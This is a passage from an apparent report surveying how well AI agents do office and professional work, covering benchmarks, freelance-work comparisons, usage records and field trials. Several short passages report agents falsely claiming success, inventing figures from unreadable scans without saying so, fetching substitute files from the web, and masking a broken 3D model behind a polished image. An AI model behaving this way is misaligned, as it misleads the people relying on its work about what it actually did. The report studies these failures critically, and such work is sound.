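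In another scenario, the agent had to write off circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed they must have been in a fridge, searched for a storage location with that name and found none. It concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. In a third scenario, the policy required employees' days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled separate days and reported that it had finished successfully.

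This small study tested two 2025 models in one simple harness, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail. The false reports of success are probably more relevant today, since many OSWorld 2.0 runs with 2026 models also stopped too soon.

### Tests based on professional work

In 2024, Xu, Song and colleagues introduced TheAgentCompany, an early simulated workplace. They copied the internal websites of a small software company and had language models play the agent's colleagues. In the first results, the best agent completed 24% of the 175 tasks, many of which involved software development.

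Later tests covered other professions. APEX-Agents, which Vidgen, Mann and colleagues released in January 2026, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task requires work across several files and applications. The best agent at the time of release completed 24.0% of them on the first attempt, but newer models have since replaced those tested.

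Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also consists of long professional tasks with verifiable results. Agents may use code, files, APIs and the web as well as the screen. According to Yuan and colleagues, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. The benchmark is therefore a better test of agents that choose their own methods, while OSWorld 2.0 focuses more on operating applications.

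Snorkel AI's website lists the top results as of early December 2026 on Agents' Last Exam and several other professional tests, most of them Snorkel AI's own.

| Test | Work | Best agent listed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam V1.1 | Long tasks from several professions | GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% |
| SnorkelLegal | Legal procedure and evidence | Gemini 4 Argon | 46.0% |
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance decisions | Grok 4.7 | 30.5% |
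| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Financial evidence and compliance | Grok 4.6 | 25.1% |
| WorkplaceAgents | Workplace documents and other deliverables | Gemini 4 Argon | 21.2% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | Astra in Codex | 15.8% |

The pass rates aren't comparable across rows, because the tests differ in length and in how strictly they define a pass, so they don't show that lawyers' work is easier for an agent than accountants' work. Results can also depend heavily on the harness. On MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks written by experts, OpenAI's Astra passed about 16 tasks in Codex but only 8 in ChatGPT.

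WeaveBench, which Li, Zhou and colleagues released in June 2026, has 114 long tasks that mix code with screen control, in areas including data analysis, documents, design and business operations. Another agent grades the results. Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and the average score was 53.25% with the Hybrid Computer Use interface and 46.37% with the CUA Driver interface. The official result for the same model, in a harness called OpenClaw, was 43.84%.

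The advantage over the official result nearly disappears when counting only tasks that scored at least 0.8, of which there were 24 with Hybrid Computer Use and 23 with OpenClaw. Codex with Hybrid Computer Use seems to have improved many middling results without producing many more that were nearly finished, but it cost about half as much per task ($1.89 compared with $3.67).

### What a simulation leaves out

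Few of the people who wrote the OSWorld 2.0 tasks were professionals in the relevant fields. About 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and trying the software. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed practitioners, whose ideas were good but took too long to collect. Companies rarely publish real workflows, which contain private data and rely on in-house tools. The tasks may therefore miss habits and exceptions that anyone in the job would know. APEX-Agents is stronger in this respect because professionals wrote its tasks.

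A checker also needs a definite answer. OSWorld 2.0 tightened the instruction or dropped the task when the range of acceptable results couldn't be defined. That makes the scores more reliable, but it removes much of what is difficult in office work, such as deciding how frank a letter to a client should be. The tests are therefore probably easier for agents than the jobs they represent.

Other omissions put the agents at a disadvantage. An employee who gets an expense claim wrong usually hears about it and corrects it, but in the simulation the first submission is final. A firm can also give an agent written skills for its own procedures and improve them each month, whereas an agent in a benchmark often sees a procedure for the first time.

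The simulated companies have no customers to lose, no auditors who return a year later and, unlike freelance projects, no clients paying for the result. An agent that picks the wrong vendor loses a few points whether the order is for 40 chairs or a year's supply of parts. An employer would care less about the average number of errors than about how expensive the worst ones could be, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

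## Agents' finished work compared with professionals' work

A program can check whether an order went to an approved vendor, but it can't judge whether a client would pay for a logo. To test work like logo design, researchers take a job that a professional has already done and give an agent the same brief and files. People then compare the agent's finished files with the professional's. Nobody has to define the correct answer in advance, so the jobs can include design, writing and video. But the score depends on who judges and how good the work has to be to pass.

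Two large tests from October 2025 compared agents' finished work with professionals' work. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects in one test and in 47.6% of comparisons in the other.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built their test from work that professionals had already done, most of it for paying clients. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240. Each consists of a brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable, and the hours and price the professional reported.

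The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones, of more than 100 hours or $10,000, pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633. In one project, the freelancer redesigned a client's engagement ring around a different cut of stone and supplied a 3D model and realistic pictures. In another, the freelancer made a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects also include data analysis and administration. The researchers excluded work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, which rules out much ordinary office work.

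Three people compare each of the agent's deliverables with the professional's version. They decide by majority vote whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

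The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Agreement that high is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

In the first results, Manus did best, completing six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so they were cheaper than average. GPT-5 completed four projects through the command line and two through the screen, too few to tell which method worked better.

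Many of the failures were basic. Nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts, which an agent can produce directly with code or a media generator.

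### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores have risen quickly since then. The July figures in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date of results | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
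| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects, almost twice as many as any other model in the table. It reached that score at its "high" effort setting, which isn't its highest setting.

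Part of the rise up to July came from better working conditions. The early tests limited computing to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard. In July the agents ran in Claude Code or Codex with screen control added, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. The earlier scores were not measured under these conditions, so it isn't possible to say how much of the rise is due to the models.

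Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models. But it passed far too many of the newer models' projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%.

A bathroom redesign shows why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right application to discover these flaws, and the AI judge couldn't reliably operate such software. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed them too.

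Agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professional longer. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, every agent analysed failed the longest tasks. Freelance projects are more varied, and the type of work seems to matter more than its length. A skilled musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music, which current agents cannot do. Agents can, however, finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

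### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built to represent the wider economy. The test covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total and are mostly done on a computer, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation from their own work, for a total of 1,320. The deliverables include slide decks, spreadsheets, design drawings and replies to customers. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

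The published results cover 220 tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more deliverables without being told who or what produced them. The agent wins if the expert prefers its work to the professional's, and ties if the expert finds them equally good. Each comparison takes more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt.

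The experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier and have newer successors, which these scores don't cover. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so when an agent's work is nearly as good as a professional's, the result depends a good deal on who is judging.

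Patwardhan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 lost points because it rarely looked at its own work. It made documents with code, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers added an instruction to convert each file to an image and inspect it, along with other advice on checking. GPT-5 then looked at its files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Serious formatting errors remained in 64% of its PowerPoint files, down from 86%.

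Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, so a test should focus on those instead of choosing tasks by share of economic output, as GDPval does. Their test, GDPx, covers fields such as chip design, finance and law. This focus makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but an employer outside those fields would learn more from GDPval's wider range.

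### Why GDPval's rates are so much higher

GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests, so the gap between 2.5% and 47.6% must come mostly from the tests themselves.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the work | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 | 7 hours on average |
| Kinds of file | Many 3D models, videos, drawings and sound files | Documents, spreadsheets and slides, with some drawings and media |
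| Brief | The original project brief | A request written for the test, with the full context |
| Judges | Trained reviewers and specialists, about 11 minutes each | Experts in the occupation, over an hour each |
| Professional's version | Marked as the reference | Unmarked |
| To pass | Satisfy the brief as well as the professional did, and be acceptable to a client | Be as good as the professional's version, or better |

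Differences in file type probably explain the most about why results differ between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. In 2025 agents wrote well but made poor videos and 3D models, and their few successes in the Remote Labor Index included reports and charts, which are common in GDPval. A freelance project may also require several matching files, such as a floor plan, a model and pictures of the same room, and one bad file can make the whole delivery unacceptable.

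Scores also depend on the standard for passing. In GDPval, an expert may prefer the agent's report when both have faults, or narrowly prefer the professional's when the agent's is perfectly usable, so 47.6% isn't the share of work that an employer could use unchanged. Judges in the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the work, which is a harder test for a deliverable that is mostly good but missing a part. They also know which version is the agent's, which may make them stricter.

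Project length probably matters less than the table suggests, since agents in July did no worse on longer freelance projects. The difference in briefing is also smaller than it looks, because the freelancers' files contain everything needed for the job. But GDPval's requests are probably clearer, since each went through an average of five human reviews. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from the requests, the models did worse. Neither test measures how well agents can work out what the task is before starting it, which employees often have to do.

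In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the rubric. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, and that the verdict on whether AI can do the staff's jobs was "not yet".

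Newer models haven't changed that conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither these two models nor four others met the standard for employees. The sample was small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation, but the results suggest that a model can satisfy a client on two freelance projects in five and still fall short of what an employer expects from its staff.

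### How agents and people did the same work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded the whole process of people and agents doing the same tasks, which finished work alone doesn't show. The researchers chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and hired three qualified people for each. Four agents also did the tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. These systems are old, so their success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

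Software divided each recording into steps, such as cleaning the data or making the slides, and matched the agents' steps with the people's. Their overall plans were similar, with 83% of steps in common, but their tools differed. People worked in Excel, PowerPoint and other graphical applications, while the agents used code for 93.8% of their work, even for visual jobs such as designing a logo and even when they could have used a graphical interface. When asked for a company's web page, one agent drew it with a Python image library and another wrote it in HTML.

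The agents used code as a general way to control a computer, but they had trouble converting their text files into Word and PowerPoint documents. Two of the three professionals who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while none of the agents did. Nobody had asked for this, but most employers would want it.

The agents were much faster and cheaper. On tasks that both an agent and a person completed correctly, the agent took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and the costs don't include the time needed to check the work.

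Some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the scans, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another struggled to extract figures from the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web for other copies. Those reports were public, so this may have done no harm, but doing the same with a firm's private accounts would be dangerous. Wang and colleagues suspect that training encourages such behaviour when it rewards an agent for producing a file, whether or not the contents are right.

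Current models probably invent data less often. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining gaps between AI and human experts no longer come from simple errors or hallucinations. That is one user's impression, and GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, from only a few months earlier, resembled the invented bills. In both cases, the agent couldn't do part of the job and delivered something that made it look as if it had.

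About a dozen of the 48 people used AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for a single step, such as finding design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and correct the AI's output. This slower group had only about three people, who may already have been less skilled, so the figure is weak evidence about delegation in general. Field studies measure time savings in real jobs more directly.

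### When checking and redoing is worth it

A simple calculation shows how often an agent has to succeed before handing work to it saves time. Suppose a job takes a person h hours. An agent attempts it first and succeeds with probability p. The person spends r hours checking the result and, if it has failed, does the whole job from scratch. The expected time is then

r + (1 − p)h

The person would have spent h hours without the agent, so the expected saving is

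h − [r + (1 − p)h] = ph − r

This assumes the person never misjudges the result and the agent costs nothing. Delegating saves time when p is greater than r/h, the time to check the result divided by the time to do the job.

The table applies this to an 11.5-hour job, the median length in the Remote Labor Index, using three of the benchmark's success rates. The checking times are illustrative.

| Success rate | Saving if checking takes 1 hour | Saving if checking takes 3 hours |
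|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Manus, 2025) | −0.7 hours | −2.7 hours |
| 20.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 1.4 hours | −0.6 hours |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 3.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

An agent that fails most of the time can therefore still save time if its work is quick to check. If checking took the judges' average of 11.4 minutes, even Manus would have saved about six minutes per job. But the judges could compare its work with the professional's finished version, which someone delegating a job doesn't have. Properly checking a spreadsheet of figures from scanned bills means going back to every bill, which may take nearly as long as typing in the numbers.

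Short tasks often fail the test for the same reason. If an email takes six minutes to write and four minutes to check against the earlier correspondence, the agent has to get more than two-thirds of such emails right to save time.

The formula underestimates the time saved when a failed attempt is still useful. If the person can repair a failed output in half the time it would take to start again, then with GPT-6 Astra's success rate and one hour of checking, the saving rises from 1.4 to 5.9 hours. Pass rates don't measure how often such a repair is possible.

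It is too optimistic when the person misses faults. Let m be the share of failed outputs that get through, and c the cost, in hours, of each one that does. The expected saving becomes

ph − r + (1 − p)m(h − c)

At Fable 5.2's success rate, if checking takes one hour and misses one failure in ten, the whole time saving disappears when a missed fault takes about 75 hours to fix. If checking misses half the failures, the saving disappears at 24 hours. A fault in a logo is unlikely to take even 24 hours to fix, but a false number in a company's accounts could take far more than 75.

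A person could also let the agent try again after a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that having an expert review several attempts, and take over if none is good enough, could save time and money. But a failed attempt is a sign that the agent may not be able to do the job, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first, and checking it takes just as long.

The agent's own cost can also be too large to ignore. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of projects. On a $200 project, it would on average have replaced about $32 of a freelancer's work, well below its $150 limit. Mazeika and colleagues publish a measure of how much agents reduce the cost of all the projects, but it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the time spent checking the work.

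People can improve on all of these figures by choosing which projects to delegate. GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% success rate is an average over very different kinds of work. If it succeeded on about 40% of one half of the projects and almost none of the other half, and checking took three hours per project, a person who delegated everything would lose about 0.6 hours per project. Someone who delegated only the first half would save 1.6 hours per delegated project.

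## Usage records and field studies of agents at work

Researchers choose the tasks in a test, so a pass rate doesn't show which work people hand to agents. The companies that run the agents have records of that work, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, have published studies of their records. The records show what people ask for, but rarely whether they used the result. Workplace experiments can show whether a tool helps, but most have tested assistants that draft or suggest text while a person does the rest of the job.

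### Who uses Codex

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed OpenAI's records up to 11 June 2026. They compared OpenAI's own staff, people with business or enterprise accounts at other organisations, and people with personal accounts. Automated classifiers labelled the requests, so the researchers didn't read any messages. The table covers everyone who had used Codex or ChatGPT in the previous 28 days.

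| Group | Share of people who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The token shares are much higher than the shares of people because Codex users use it heavily. In organisations, the average Codex user generates about ten times as much text with Codex as the average person does with ChatGPT. For personal accounts, the ratio is about twenty or more. An agent's output includes the code and commands it writes along the way, so people may never read much of this text.

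A few heavy users can also make agent use look more common in a profession than it is. In organisations' legal teams, Codex generated 17.6% of all tokens, but on average only 1.9% of each user's tokens, because most of those users hadn't tried it.

The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The researchers used a classifier to label each request as software development, other work or personal use, then grouped people by the type of request they made most often. Non-developers increased faster than developers, but they started from a small base and include people who use Codex for hobbies, study or their own finances. OpenAI opened Codex to free accounts and released its desktop apps during the year, so easier access probably explains some of the growth.

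OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the models well, but its legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January. By early April, Codex generated about 20% of their output tokens, and a month later about 75%. The increase coincided with a company-wide effort to promote Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. Staff also have reasons to use their employer's product that are unrelated to how well it works. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI isn't representative of other organisations. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

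Whether someone uses Codex or ChatGPT is only a rough guide to whether they use an agent. In early June, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex involved an external tool, as did 21.9% of those in ChatGPT. The data also end before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July, and people may now use that instead of Codex for office work.

### What people ask Codex to do

Another classifier sorted requests by the result the user wanted, so a request for a sales chart should count as data analysis even if Codex writes code to draw it.

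Software tasks were the most common in all three groups. People asked Codex to write, explain and test code, configure applications and keep systems running. In outside organisations, sales, marketing and recruiting staff also often used it to produce documents and other writing. OpenAI's staff used it for the widest range of work, including research, planning and communication.

People also began to reuse written procedures, called skills. The share of weekly users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. By then it was 30.4% in organisations and 96.2% among OpenAI's staff. Some skills, such as one for generating images, come with Codex, so these figures don't measure how many people had written their own.

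The study used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. This part of the study used a random 0.1% of personal accounts, drawn only from those whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request estimated at one hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

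These are shares of users, not of requests. Someone who makes one eight-hour request and a hundred small ones in a month counts in full, so the figure rises when people use Codex more, even if they ask for the same kinds of thing. A simple model shows how much this could explain. If each request has a probability q of being that long, a user who makes n requests makes at least one long one with probability

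1 − (1 − q)^n

If q stayed the same, each user would have to make about 14 times as many requests for this to rise from 2.1% to 25.6%. Heavier use alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. People probably started asking for larger jobs, and new users with more ambitious projects may also have joined.

### What people do with Claude Cowork

The picture is very different for Claude Cowork, which Anthropic built for people who don't program. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May, drawn from more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted them into 20 categories, of which these were the largest:

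| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales | 4.0% |

The first category includes combining scattered updates into one report, reconciling spreadsheets and writing checklists for new staff. Anthropic calls both this category and the content work "the work around the work", because they support many jobs but are rarely the main part of one. A lawyer, for example, might have Claude format and file documents but make the legal judgments herself.

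The data don't fully support that interpretation, because the categories describe the work and not the person's job. A session spent reconciling accounts is classified the same way whether the user is an accountant, for whom it may well be the main part of the job, or a shop owner who does the books on Sundays. Business operations, the largest category, is also larger because finance, marketing and human resources have no categories of their own, so much of that work is counted there. Legal and compliance work has its own category, with 1.3% of sessions.

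Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* states that more than 90% of Cowork use isn't software development. That is correct if only the category called software development is excluded. Running software and infrastructure is also technical work, and excluding that category too leaves about 84% of sessions.

Anthropic collected at most a fixed number of sessions per hour. If the limit were 100, a session in an hour with 200 sessions would be five times as likely to be included as one in an hour with 1,000. The method therefore underrepresents busy hours, and it can't measure total use of Cowork or how fast use is growing. The shares also shifted around 11 May, apparently because of a change in how the system labelled sessions, and Anthropic used only data from after the shift.

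OpenAI and Anthropic also measure usage differently. Johnston and colleagues work out each person's mix of tasks and then average across people, while Anthropic counts sessions. If one person in a group of ten has 90 programming sessions and the other nine have ten office sessions each, programming makes up half of all sessions but only 10% of the average person's use. If programmers are also Cowork's heaviest users, averaging across people would make its use look even less technical.

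But different counting methods can't explain why one product is used mostly for software and the other mostly for office work. A more likely reason is that programmers already had Codex or Claude Code when Anthropic created Cowork for everyone else. The Cowork data also predate July, when Cowork reached phones and the web, so Anthropic's later figures may look different. Anthropic's (2026) Economic Index report for June groups Cowork sessions with ordinary chats, so the report is less useful for studying agents.

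### Perplexity's agents

People used Perplexity's first agent, which is part of its Comet web browser, more for personal tasks than for work. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) used records of hundreds of millions of interactions and found that 55% of requests to the agent were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Courses and shopping together accounted for 22% of requests. Adoption was higher in richer and better-educated countries and among people in digital or knowledge-intensive work.

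In February 2026 Perplexity released Computer, an agent that can also run code, create files and use outside services. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) classified 100,000 requests to it from its first three months. Research and analysis was the largest category, at 25.8%, followed by creating documents and other materials, at 18.6%. By subject, software and IT accounted for 13.8% and finance for 10.8%. About 5% of requests asked what the product could do, which suggests that many users were still trying it out.

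| | Codex | Claude Cowork | Perplexity Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period (2026) | Four weeks to 11 June | 11–31 May | 27 February–27 May |
| Sample | 4% of outside users | Up to a fixed number of sessions per hour | Random requests |
| What the shares describe | The average person's requests | Sessions | Requests |
| Most common work | Software tasks | Business operations | Research and analysis |

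People give agents a wide range of work outside programming, but it is harder to say how common this is among office workers in general, because each study covers only people who chose one company's product. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, reports that most research on usage comes from American platforms, with little about Chinese ones.

### Activity and accepted work

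Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a contract. The first version omits a clause, the second has the wrong format and the third is fine. The company's records show three requests and the tokens used for all three versions, but the employee has one usable summary. A better agent would have produced that summary on the first request, with less recorded activity.

The estimated hours have a similar weakness because they measure the size of the request. "Build a website where my customers can book appointments" takes a few seconds to type but might take a person several days to do, so a classifier might assign it eight hours or more. It would assign the same figure if the agent delivered a broken page and the user gave up.

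Token counts are the least direct measure of finished work. In June 2026 the median member of OpenAI's legal staff generated 13 times as many output tokens as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. The 13-fold rise overstates any growth in the lawyers' work. Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the rise in tokens to people switching from chat to agents, which generate more text for the same job.

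Evidence from programming shows that activity can grow much more than output. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* summarises a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180%. But the gains from AI coding tools shrank to 50% for the number of projects and 30% for the number of software releases, probably because people still had to do other steps before a release. Office work has similar steps, such as a manager's approval of a report or a client's decision about a proposal. Office work is harder to study because it seldom leaves a public record like a software release. Once a user downloads a spreadsheet, the agent's maker usually can't tell whether the user sent it to the client or discarded it.

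### The same request to a search engine and an agent

The 2026 Perplexity study also compared Computer, an agent, with Perplexity's Search, a simpler tool that answers questions with cited sources. The researchers looked at 100,000 people who used both and found pairs of sessions, one in each tool, that the same person had started with almost identical requests. They kept only pairs in which Computer had taken some action that Search can't, such as running a command, and sampled 10,000 of them.

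Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that using Computer cut the time to complete a task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36.

Nobody timed a person doing any of these tasks. The researchers took Computer's log and assigned a manual time to each action that a Search user would have to perform, such as 15 minutes to write a file, 10 to edit one, 5 to run a command and 2 to export a file. For example, if Computer wrote four files, made eight edits, ran 25 commands and exported two files, the manual time would be

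4 × 15 + 8 × 10 + 25 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 269 minutes

The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes that Computer spent working and a fixed 10 minutes for the person to write the instructions and review the result.

This method can overstate the time saved when the agent makes mistakes. If Computer made the eight edits to correct its own errors, a careful person wouldn't have needed them, but they would still add 80 minutes to the estimated manual time. As a check, the researchers had a language model estimate the manual time from the request alone, and its estimates averaged 227 minutes. This avoids the problem with the log, but it is still a guess, because nobody did the work by hand. In interviews, 25 active users reported much larger gains, with a median speed-up of about 25 times. However, they were recalling their own successes, and the researchers had recruited them from people who kept using the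 product.

On average, Computer would still save time if the assumed manual times were nearly seven times too high, or if the person spent almost four hours on oversight. Ten minutes of oversight does seem short, since the average session contained 5.3 user messages and the result was supposed to replace more than four hours of work. Wang and colleagues found that the people they recorded worked more slowly when they handed over whole tasks, largely because they had to check and correct the work.

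A more important assumption is that Computer's work was good enough to use. If the person had to redo half of the tasks by hand, the average time would rise from 36 to about 170 minutes, and the time saved would fall from 87% to 37%.

The researchers judged quality only by users' follow-up messages. Among pairs in which both sessions had several messages, users expressed clear dissatisfaction, such as a correction or an error report, after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. The difference is encouraging, but this measure misses users who don't notice an invented figure and those who leave without replying.

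The pairs aren't quite an experiment either, because users decided which product to try and when. If many of them turned to Computer after getting poor results from Search, the comparison would include too many tasks that suit Computer. The researchers also excluded sessions in which Computer only looked things up, where it had the least to add.

The study concludes that delegation frees people to verify and extend the work instead of directing each step, but users' follow-up messages to Computer and Search differed only slightly. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, 10.5% of follow-up messages to Computer were requests for verification, compared with 9.7% for Search. Requests to add something to the result made up 14.2% for Computer and 12.5% for Search. Computer asked a clarifying question in 16.9% of sessions, so agents in real use sometimes ask when an instruction is incomplete.

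The study also found that Computer leads people to attempt work outside their own field. Among 8,000 users, 59% of requests to Computer fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of requests to Search. But the researchers inferred each user's occupation from the topics they searched for most often. This method makes searches more likely than Computer requests to match the occupation, so it may explain at least part of the nine-point gap.

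The researchers also report that 23% of requests to Computer involved a task that never appeared in a sample of the same people's searches. They matched requests and searches to a US government list of 18,796 job tasks. The 5,000 sampled searches averaged 2.38 matches each, so they could cover at most about 11,900 tasks. More than a third of the list had to be missing from the sample, whatever people searched for. People surely use Computer for some work that Search can't do, such as building websites, but 23% is a poor estimate of how much.

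### Assistants in people's own jobs

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the workplace experiments, which involved 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive an AI tool built into the applications they already used for email, meetings and writing. Random selection matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how busy they are.

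The experiment lasted six months, and 80% of the workers who received the tool used it in the second half. They spent two fewer hours a week on email and less time working outside regular hours. Dillon and colleagues detected no other change in how much work people did or which tasks they did.

Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, far less than Perplexity's 87%. The figures are compatible because the first covers a whole week and the second covers only jobs that people had chosen for an agent. The tool in the experiment was also an assistant, which could speed up an email but could not complete an expense claim on its own, so the results don't establish what agents would do. However, they show that saving time on one activity needn't change what a person produces, which is a reason not to treat an agent's estimated time savings as extra output.

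One possible explanation is that the firms hadn't reorganised any work. A person can answer email faster without asking anyone, but can't drop a weekly report unless the people who read it agree. Johnston and colleagues compare agents to electric motors, an example they take from the economist Paul David. Factories at first replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the floor, which took decades. The comparison is plausible, but on its own it would let someone excuse any disappointing result by saying the gains will come later.

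Other field experiments have tested assistants. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes one in Alibaba's customer service, where the AI appeared to disrupt the routines of the best-performing staff. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* is the registration of a trial at a large technology firm, in which an AI listened to sales and support calls and suggested what the employee could do. In both, an employee still dealt with the customer.

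### Few trials of agents outside programming

Very few randomised trials have tested agents in non-coding work, and those with results mostly used tasks set by the researchers. The closest to a real job is a trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025). It recruited 162 identity administrators, who manage the rules for signing in to an organisation's systems. All did the same four kinds of task, such as merging overlapping rules and finding security gaps, but only a randomly chosen group had an agent to help.

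The group with the agent was 48% more accurate, and took 43% less time at equal accuracy. These effects are large, and the participants do this work for a living. But Microsoft was testing its own product, which it built specifically for these tasks. The result is good evidence for a specialised agent working alongside an expert, but we can't infer much from it about a general agent left to work alone.

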